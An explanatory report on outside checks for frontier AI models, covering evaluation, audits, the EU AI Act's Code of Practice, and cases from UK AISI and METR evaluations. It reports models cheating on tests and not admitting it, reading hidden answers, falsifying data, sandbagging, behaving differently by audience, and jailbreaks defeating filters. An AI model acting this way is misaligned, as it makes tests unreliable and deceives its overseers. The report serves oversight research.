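# Safeguards for frontier AI models: outside evaluation, incident reporting and oversight bodies

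## Why outside checks on frontier AI models are proposed

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and summarise a contract, whereas older AI systems did one job. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, develop frontier models and have largely decided for themselves how to test them and when to release them. Researchers and governments have proposed safeguards that would involve outside testers and auditors in those decisions, along with public bodies that have the power to inspect and act.

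Definitions of a frontier model differ. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, defined frontier models as highly capable models, trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, that could pose severe risks to public safety. They acknowledged that this was too imprecise for a law, and a regulator cannot know which models are dangerous before someone has tested them. As a stopgap, they suggested using the amount of computation in training, with 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations as a possible threshold. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, prefer a moving threshold that includes any general-purpose model whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed threshold for size or computing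 power.

### How developers build, test and release a model

The developer, the company that builds a model, first collects and cleans a very large body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, an algorithm runs through this data for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and adjusts the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output. Post-training then refines the result, for example by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Finally, engineers add filters, web access and other tools to make a product. Nobody writes the model's skills in by hand, so the developer has to test the model to find out what it can do.

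An evaluation tests what a model can do, how it tends to behave or how well its safeguards hold. Some evaluations are fixed sets of questions or tasks. In others, known as red-teaming, people act as attackers and search for weaknesses. Developers often use new models in their own research and operations before releasing them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a synthesis by more than 100 independent experts, the leading companies have internal systems more capable than any the public can use. Developers release models in two main ways. They can keep the weights and sell access over the internet, or publish the weights for anyone to download, after which they can never recall them.

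One model can create risks on a national scale, partly because models are vastly cheaper to run than to train. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so, as Anderljung and colleagues observed, far more people can afford to misuse a frontier model than to make one. A few models also underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, and a single flaw can spread through all of them.

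Cyberattacks are the best documented of the severe risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a competition in which an AI agent (a model set up to carry out tasks with little supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminals and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI, though it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders gain more. The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop such a weapon. It is hard to judge how much the need for materials still holds novices back.

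Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In February 2026 the same experts judged that AI systems then lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas. The worry became more concrete in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent was involved in a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. That month Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported on cyber tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. All five models cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. Such cheating falls far short of loss of control, but it makes tests less reliable as a warning of it.

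### The argument for outside checks

One reason for outside checks is that developers know what data went into their models, what safety problems came up during development and how the models did on internal tests, while outsiders mostly do not. Outsiders also cannot rebuild a model to find out, because training costs too much. Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some of this information secret, including trade secrets and security, so publishing everything is not a realistic remedy.

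Developers hold the information about their models and also gain from releasing them. A developer that holds a model back for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Brundage and colleagues say this creates a structural conflict of interest inside the company, with pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early. Even well-intentioned developers can fall into groupthink.

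Developers also largely write the rules they follow. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI for seven years, said in an interview that they "kind of write their own rules" (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks describing how they plan to manage severe risks, but the frameworks differ in the risks they cover and in what happens when a model crosses a threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no established mechanism for checking, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

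Part of the harm would fall on people who neither built nor bought the model, such as patients whose hospital is shut down by an attacker using it. Economists call this an externality, and it means that even a well-run company has too little reason to spend on prevention. Lawsuits could in principle make the developer pay for the harm, but it is often hard to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread across the companies that build, adapt and use the model.

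These premises support a check by someone who can see the private information and has no stake in the release, but they do not establish who that should be or whether an outsider would find anything. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public supervision, arguing that governments struggle to keep enough specialists and that no single institution should hold all the power of oversight. There is some early evidence that outsiders can find problems. UK AISI and its American counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), have found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then dealt with them.

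Precedent gives a further reason to act early. The United States began requiring approval of new medicines before sale only after a drug, sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people in 1937. In early aviation, by contrast, industry leaders themselves championed the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they believed aircraft would not reach their commercial potential without federal safety standards. Something similar may be true of AI, because as long as nobody verifies safety claims, a careless company can make the same claims as a careful one at lower cost.

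### The argument against

Outside checks cost money, and the more confidence they have to provide, the more they cost. If only some developers submit to them, careful developers pay for the checks and fall behind careless ones that don't. This is mainly an objection to voluntary schemes, and it is much weaker if every frontier developer has the same duty.

Regulating AI in time is hard because models improve from month to month while major laws take years. A rule may fit the models that existed when it was drafted but not those in use when it is enforced. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the problem to that of the hobbits in *The Lord of the Rings* who try to hurry Treebeard, a tree that needs a day to say hello. Policymakers risk entrenching measures that do not work if they act early, and leaving the public exposed if they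 wait for proof. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the evidence dilemma and does not claim to resolve it.

Inspectors with deep access could also expose model weights to theft or reveal details that would help someone misuse the model. Brundage and colleagues reply that financial auditors and prospective buyers of a company routinely see confidential material under controlled terms. But protecting such material can also restrict what evaluators publish. In September 2026 Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies, with a right to publish their findings. Anthropic would keep the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, though it could not remove a finding merely for being unfavourable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko, in *Can independent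 AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that a company that begins by reserving such a right has "already lost the game in terms of safety".

False reassurance is probably the most serious objection to outside checks, since a poor check can be worse than none if people relax other precautions because of it. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) summarizes the objection. The American energy company Enron had auditors, yet its accounts proved fraudulent. The public tends to think that a clean audit guarantees the absence of fraud, but auditors promise much less. AI adds technical difficulties. Results from tests before release do not reliably predict how a model behaves in use, and a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, reported that frontier models respond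 differently depending on whom they appear to be dealing with. The effects were small on average, but answers to employees of AI companies tended to be more cautious. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators amid doubts about both the science and the field's independence.

Finally, there may be too few competent inspectors. Inspection requires both technical and governance expertise, and the companies under inspection often hire away the people who have it. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for each role on the development team. Brundage told Kahn that his solution is to assemble mixed teams from audit firms, cybersecurity companies, nonprofits and universities. That would broaden the range of skills but do less to increase the number of inspectors.

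### How the safeguards fit together

Six safeguards recur in the laws and proposals:

- Risk management is the developer's own work of identifying, measuring and reducing severe risks, usually under a written safety and security framework.
- Third-party evaluation is testing of the model by people or organisations outside the developer.
- An audit is a check of the developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, using non-public information.
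- Incident reporting is the recording and sharing of events in which a model has caused, or could cause, severe harm.
- A contingency plan sets out in advance what the developer will do when a safeguard fails, up to shutting the model down.
- A public oversight body supervises developers and, where the law allows, can compel them to do all of the above.

Suppose a developer concludes from its risk management that its new model gives a novice no meaningful help with a biological weapon. Evaluators test that claim on the model itself, while auditors check whether the company ran the tests it describes and whether anyone there had the authority to stop the release. If a user gets such help anyway, an incident report shows that the earlier checks missed something, and the contingency plan limits the damage while the developer fixes the problem. Each of these steps depends on the developer's consent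 unless a public body can require it.

Engineers use the term "defence in depth" for layering safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. This works only to the extent that the layers fail independently. If evaluators and auditors both rely on the same information from the developer, an omission in that information can cause both to miss the same problem.

Few countries have all the safeguards in place. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. It found that most were relatively well prepared in their institutions and organisation but weaker in evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

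### The origin of the proposals, 2023 to 2024

Anderljung and colleagues proposed most of these safeguards in July 2023. Some of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, others at universities and research institutes. They argued that frontier models needed their own rules because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and capabilities spread fast through publication, imitation or theft. They thought self-regulation would probably not be enough. They wanted a process for setting safety standards, requirements to register and report so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and some means of enforcement, possibly a licence. The standards would include risk assessments before release, scrutiny by external experts and monitoring after release.

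*The EU AI Act* (Bas, Salinas and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society in which 98% favoured audits, evaluations, red-teaming and risk assessments before release. A smaller majority, 78%, supported requiring developers to register large training runs in advance. The survey measured opinion at a time when almost nobody had tried these measures on a frontier model.

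Governments were drafting rules and guidance in the same period. The European Parliament's version of the EU AI Act, from May 2023, placed seven duties on providers of "foundation models" and mentioned model evaluation "with the involvement of independent experts". Bas and colleagues found the duties generally adequate but thin. The draft gave evaluation as an example of a suitable method without clearly requiring it, and contained little about what should happen after release. The Parliament acknowledged in the draft that methods for third-party auditing were still under development. The Act adopted in 2024 instead uses the category of general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, and its enforcement powers over such models have applied since August 2026. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) lists two other government texts from 2023, the British guidance *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI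 Safety* and US Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked.

In July 2023, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would have their systems tested internally and externally before release. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed at the Seoul summit in May 2024, where governments also signed a declaration. Computer Weekly later reported on an expert review that identified a gap in the evidence about these voluntary commitments and noted the argument that developers' incentives conflict with thorough risk assessment.

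The US government still relies mainly on promises from AI companies. In December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

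## Managing risk through a model's whole life

Developers carry out risk management themselves, and the EU AI Act requires it for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", its legal category for the most capable models. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that arises from capabilities only the most advanced models have, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the businesses that build on a model. The duties fall on the "provider", the company that places the model on the market, which for a frontier model is normally the developer.

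### How a model comes under the rules

*Article 51* of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, sets out two ways for a model to enter the category. A model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Commission can also designate a model it judges equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, the 60 independent experts who advise the Commission's AI Office.

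Capabilities are hard to establish before a model exists, so the Act uses the amount of computation in training as a proxy. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, a tenth of the figure that Anderljung and colleagues suggested in 2023. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights therefore passes the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

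Under *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. *Recital 112* notes that providers can do this well before training ends because they plan large runs and reserve the computing power in advance. In the same notice, the provider may argue that its model is an exception. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) says this argument must rest on the model's capabilities. If the argument fails, the model stays in the category. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

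Training compute is only loosely related to what a model can do, so a threshold based on it can cover too many models. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice raised this concern in a statement attached to the chapter (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*). They had assumed that the duties would apply to about 5 to 15 providers, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold or give providers a fast way to contest it.

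The threshold can also miss dangerous models. A better training algorithm can produce the same ability with fewer operations, and a developer can make a finished model more capable by giving it new tools or more computing time per task. Legislators expected some of this. In *Recital 111* they called the threshold "initial" and wanted the Commission to adjust it and add measures of capability. The Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, but only after someone has noticed it. In 2025 the Commission's Joint Research Centre presented six expert reports on classifying models, including one on compute thresholds (JRC (2025)). The threshold in the July 2026 text was still 10<sup>25</sup>.

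### The Code of Practice and its signatories

The Act requires providers in the category to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, but it gives little detail on how to do so. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, provides that detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

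Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that declines must show some other way that it meets its legal duties. Signing makes compliance with the Act easier to show, though the AI Office can still find a signatory in breach. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore seems to have overstated the Code's legal effect when it expected regulators to take adherence as showing compliance, a "presumption of conformity" that it thought would be a strong incentive to sign.

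Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies had signed the code by 1 August 2025. In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. An April copy of the Commission's list had 28 names. By September, eight smaller organisations were no longer listed and one had been added. None of the eight was a frontier developer, so the change matters little here.

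xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It accepted that this part promotes safety but called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" (The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025)). Meta refused to sign at all, on the ground that the Code restricts innovation, and it was still absent from the list in September 2026. It did sign a separate EU code in 2026, on marking AI-generated content, as CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* reports. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, three leading Chinese developers, are not on the list either.

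### What the developer does at each step

Under the Safety and Security chapter, a signatory starts with a general framework, then produces a report on each model, and returns to earlier steps when something changes.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Current and planned models, past incidents | Risk tiers, planned mitigations, forecasts, division of responsibility | AI Office, unredacted, within five business days of approval |
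| Risk identification | Four named risks, broader risk types, incident data | A list of risks, with scenarios | Developer's staff; AI Office through the Model Report |
| Risk analysis | Research, forecasts, scenarios, evaluations | An estimate of each harm's probability and severity | Developer's staff; outside evaluators for their own tests; AI Office through the Model Report |
| Acceptance decision | Estimates, tiers, a safety margin | A decision to proceed, restrict or stop | Management; AI Office through the Model Report |
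| Mitigation | The decision, tests of existing safeguards | Filters, access limits, protection of the weights | Developer's staff; AI Office through the Model Report |
| Model Report | Results of the steps above | A reasoned case that the risk is acceptable | AI Office by the time of release; the public at most a summary |
| Monitoring and updates | User feedback, incidents, outside research, new tests | A new assessment and a revised report | AI Office within five business days of approval |

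A safety and security framework covers all of a developer's models in the category. The developer must approve it within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. It sets out when staff will run quick tests during training and which mitigations the company will need at each risk tier. It must also include a forecast of when the developer will have a model above the highest tier its existing models have reached. The Commission is considering forecasts that combine estimates from across the industry, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*. At least once a year, the developer reviews whether the framework is still adequate and whether staff have followed it.

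**Risk identification.** Every signatory has to consider four risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where a model makes it much easier to carry out an attack or makes the attack much worse.
- Loss of control over a model.
- Cyber offence, where a model enables large and sophisticated attacks, for instance by finding vulnerabilities automatically.
- Harmful manipulation, where a model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

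The developer then looks for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and keeps those that meet the Act's definition of systemic risk. For each one, it writes scenarios that describe how the harm could happen.

**Risk analysis** draws on evaluations and on evidence that isn't specific to the model, such as incident databases, forecasts and expert interviews. Testers must make a serious effort to bring out the most a model can do, which is known as elicitation. They must be at least as skilled as the attackers in the scenario, and must reduce the chance of sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability. According to the chapter, 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. In most cases, independent outsiders must also test the model.

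The developer uses all this to estimate the probability and severity of each risk. The estimate can be a range of percentages and euros, or a word such as "moderate". This choice of format makes estimates hard to compare, because two companies can use the same word for quite different dangers.

A risk tier is a level of danger that the developer defines mainly by what a model can do. The tiers for each of the four named risks must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The developer must explain in advance how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin, because tests may have missed some of the model's abilities, the model may improve later, and attackers may bypass the safeguards.

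A developer may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to restrict or withhold the model, add mitigations, and repeat the risk identification, analysis and decision. Because the rule covers development, a dangerous result in the middle of training already requires a decision.

Safety mitigations reduce the harm a model does in use. A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor its inputs and outputs, or give vetted users access first. These measures have to withstand attempts to defeat them, such as jailbreaking, which means wording requests to get past a refusal.

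Security mitigations keep others from stealing the weights. The developer specifies which attackers it means to stop, and these must include non-state outside groups. The chapter describes such a group as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and their own attack infrastructure. Standard measures include encryption, a register of every copy of the weights and background checks on staff. A developer need not take these measures for a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little.

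**The Model Report.** For each model, the developer writes a Safety and Security Model Report, in which it argues that the risks are acceptable and names the conditions under which that argument would no longer hold. The report contains the evaluation results, how the testers obtained them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that AI Office staff can see how the model behaved. It must also include the developer's plans for developing the model over the next six months and any available reports from outside evaluators.

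The AI Office receives the report by the day of release, redacted only where national security law requires. If the Office considers that the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends an interim version with the main reasons without delay. The developer does not have to wait for approval before releasing the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified the lack of any established check on a developer's decision before release. The reporting requirement fills only part of that gap, because the Office may examine the developer's reasoning only after the public has the model.

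The public sees much less, because developers publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may also remove sensitive commercial information. CSET criticised the rule for sharply limiting outside scrutiny.

The chapter divides responsibility for risk within a company into four roles. A board committee or similar body oversees the process. Executives who run research or products own the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and may not also run research or products, so that no one checks a release they need to happen. An internal auditor or equivalent advises the board on whether the arrangement is adequate. All of them need enough staff, money, information and computing power. Developers must not retaliate against workers who take concerns to the authorities.

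The division of responsibility seems to have confused companies, since the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies it as the part of this commitment that most needs clarification and provides a detailed checklist.

**Monitoring and updates.** After release, the developer collects user feedback, watches forums and software repositories for signs of misuse, and gives independent researchers free access to the model. In July 2026 the AI Office discussed with signatories how data on real-world use could supplement pre-release tests (CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*). The developer also takes any incident into account in its risk assessment, and has a separate duty to report it by set deadlines.

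The developer must update the Model Report when it has reason to think the report's argument no longer holds. New tools, further training, a serious incident or a better testing method can each be a reason. If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must complete the new assessment and report before customers get the change. It must also write a new report on its most capable models every six months, unless a model's abilities and behaviour are unchanged, a more capable model is less than a month away, or the model is no riskier than one the developer has already assessed.

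### A worked example

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, twenty times the threshold. It knows from the plan that the model will fall under the rules, so it notifies the Commission within two weeks, long before training ends.

The developer's framework measures cyber ability by how often a model, working alone, takes over a simulated company network. A model reaches tier 2 if it succeeds in 20% of attempts against a weakly defended network, and tier 3 if it does so against a well-defended one. As a safety margin, the developer will treat a 10% success rate on the well-defended network as tier 3. None of its earlier models has reached tier 2.

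Staff run a quick test after each quarter of training. The model succeeds in 5% of attempts on the weak network at the first test and 35% at the second, which puts it in tier 2 with half the run left. No customer can use it yet, so the immediate dangers are theft and misuse inside the company. The executive in charge of research pauses the run while engineers move the weights to more secure machines and cut the number of staff with access. The chief risk officer checks that these are the measures the framework requires for tier 2, and training resumes. The chapter does not require a separate notice to the AI Office at this point. If the result leads the developer to revise its framework, the Office must receive the revision within five business days of its approval.

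When training ends, the developer fully assesses the model. Its own testers and an outside team give the model better tools and more time. The model succeeds in 70% of attempts on the weak network and 4% on the well-defended one, and remains in tier 2. A red team then gets past the filter that blocks requests for attack code. The developer repairs the filter, repeats the test, and limits the most powerful cyber functions to vetted security firms. Management now judges the risk acceptable.

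The Model Report sets out these scores, the failed filter and the repair. It also specifies that the argument for release will no longer hold if the model reaches 10% on the well-defended network. The AI Office has the report on the day of release.

Five months later, the developer wants to let the model work longer on each task. In tests with the new setting, the model succeeds in 12% of attempts on the well-defended network, so the developer has to treat it as tier 3. The developer can keep the old setting, or put the tier 3 mitigations in place, assess the risks again and update the report before any customer gets the change.

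### How well developers' documents meet the Code

There is little independent evidence on this, and most of it is old. CSET described assessments from before the Code took effect, which found that acceptable levels of risk were almost never defined. In one review, fewer than half of the firms reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism or cyberterrorism. Judging by these findings, the chapter asks for much more than companies were doing then.

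Some companies' safety documents have since adopted the Code's structure. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), for example, covers the four named risks, defines tiers by capability and describes the mitigations for each tier. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reports that OpenAI set out in July 2026 how its practices align with the Code. In both cases, companies are describing their own procedures, and a framework can have every required heading even if its tests are weak.

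The AI Office is better placed to judge because it holds the unredacted frameworks and reports. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, soon after gaining its enforcement powers, and included additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### Developers set their own limits

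The main weakness of the scheme is that the developer decides where the tiers lie and how much risk is acceptable. The chapter requires the developer to make the tiers measurable and justify them, but it does not set a limit on acceptable risk. If the developer in the example had put tier 3 at 60% on the well-defended network, with a margin at 50%, the same model with its 12% score would have stayed in tier 2. The company would not have needed stronger mitigations and would still have followed its framework.

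CSET sees some protection in requiring a developer to set its criteria in advance, because the developer then cannot quietly become more tolerant just before a release. The developer can still revise the framework, but each revision needs a changelog with reasons, and the AI Office gets the new version, so the regulator would at least be able to see a convenient late change.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, objects that the Office is enforcing definitions it has little power over and cannot easily compare. Developers choose what counts as safe, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. Martino Lena argues that nobody compels them to disclose these choices as decisions, and proposes a public taxonomy that would make them visible without dictating them. The complaint about disclosure is slightly overstated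 for signatories, because the chapter requires them to keep track of key decisions and show them to the Office on request. The definitions are still hard to compare, however, and the public cannot make such requests.

The usual reply is that tiers written into law would soon be out of date. For example, the chapter's drafters were already questioning the compute threshold a year after the Act passed. A fixed cyber tier could also become outdated as models improve and defenders change their networks, and it could tie developers to a test that researchers no longer trust. The Code instead asks for methods that are at least "state of the art", a standard that changes without amendment.

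This is a strong argument against fixed tiers, but it gives much weaker support for leaving the tiers to developers, since a public body could also set and revise them. It is less clear that a public body would revise them quickly enough. The drafters suggested reviewing the Code about every two years, with emergency changes in rare cases, and the Commission did not change the compute threshold for two years despite its duty to amend it when necessary. As a compromise, the AI Office could set minimum tiers for the four named risks and revise them often, while developers remained free to be stricter. The Office already receives every signatory's framework, so it could begin by publishing how much their tiers differ.

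## Testing by outside evaluators

Developers assign each model to one of their own risk tiers, based mostly on tests they run themselves. Outside evaluators test the model separately to check whether they get the same result and to look for problems the developer missed. Their findings do not bind the developer, which still decides whether to release the model.

### Private evaluators and government institutes

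Private evaluators tend to specialise. METR, a research nonprofit, measures the length of tasks a model can complete without help, especially in software and AI research. Apollo Research looks for deception and sabotage by models. SecureBio, also a nonprofit, covers biological risks, and the security company Irregular tests models' hacking ability. Government institutes such as UK AISI and its American counterpart have a broader remit and can draw on the state's expertise. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for instance, reviewed the design of UK AISI's latest cyber test.

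Several evaluators may test one model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the company's tests of the model, includes results from UK AISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular.

### From the agreement to the developer's response

Before an evaluation starts, the developer and the evaluator agree on which risks to test, which version of the model to use, how long the testing will last, and what the evaluator may publish. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement. It focused more on the model's capabilities than on its alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developer intends. METR thought that models' limited capabilities were still the main barrier to a catastrophic loss of control, but expected alignment to matter more as models improve.

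The developer then gives the evaluator access to the model, usually over the internet. METR received the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a version without safeguards. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI also provided answers to a questionnaire about risk and a guide to setting up its coding software.

Evaluators want a version without safeguards because a model may be able to do a task that it refuses. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical laboratory knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Experts' consensus answers score 80% on this test. The model scored 63%, but it refused many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The true figure lies somewhere between 63% and 90%, and testing a version that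 answers every question would show where.

The next step is elicitation, in which evaluators rewrite prompts, give the model tools and more computing time, or train it further on the task. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the tools must be at least equivalent to those the model will have in real products.

Evaluators choose tests according to what they want to learn. To measure dangerous abilities, they set tasks and count how many the model completes. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top category.

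In tests of behaviour, evaluators put the model in a situation where it could misbehave and count how often it does. Tests of safeguards check whether the model and its filters block harmful requests. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes one such test, with 542 biology prompts written by experts. The test gives one score for refusing hazardous prompts and another for answering harmless ones, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first.

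The evaluator then writes a report, which the developer generally checks for confidential material. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's June report. METR did not change its conclusions after this review, but noted that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. It therefore warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. The terms vary between developers. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

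Finally, the developer can respond by repairing a safeguard and testing it again, restricting who gets the model, or releasing the model and publishing the finding. For example, OpenAI checked GPT-6 Astra against the jailbreaks that testers had found in earlier rounds. A test can also lead to repairs in other products. Some of the model's successes in Irregular's challenges relied on previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, which Irregular is now disclosing to the organisations responsible.

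### UK AISI's test on a simulated company network

On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published its hardest cyber test so far, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, it was designed without a weak point for models to find, and it followed many practices that security experts recommend. The institute spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The fictional company does sensitive commercial research, and a model had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network without human help.

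| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network as recently as April. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said his staff had expected the new network "to hold for a lot longer".

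Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary user could do. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists others. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no security team was there to respond. A real team would have had a median of 15 hours to notice the faster model. The network was small, had no real users and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations rely partly on cloud services. A mistake in the setup let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

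The mistake makes it less certain that either model could have completed the whole attack as designed. It does not easily explain why both did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt on the same test. The results are therefore strong evidence that hacking ability rose quickly within a few months, but weaker evidence of how a well-staffed company would fare. The institute said the results support OpenAI's judgement that both newer models have reached "Critical", the company's threshold for models that can attack hardened targets on their own.

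UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI released the model about a week later, and the institute's results became public about two weeks after that.

### A measurement that cheating spoiled

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol produced a much less clear result. METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would need to complete it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its time horizon. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for instance by finding the expected answer in hidden source code. On its standard test setup, METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had evaluated.

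The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating. The time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and above 270 hours if it counted as success, though the latter is well outside the range the tasks can measure reliably. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement.

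It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion may well be right, but it relied on long-term trends and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, so it was less independent than the evaluation as a whole. In July, UK AISI found that all five models in its cyber tests cheated, which suggests that other evaluators will have the same difficulty. In November, METR warned more broadly in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that it is becoming harder to measure what new models can do.

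### Two tests of how GPT-6 Astra behaves

UK AISI and Apollo Research both examined GPT-6 Astra's behaviour, and their results look contradictory at first. Apollo gave the model a simulated research task and found that it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%). GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100 runs, so this seems a very large improvement.

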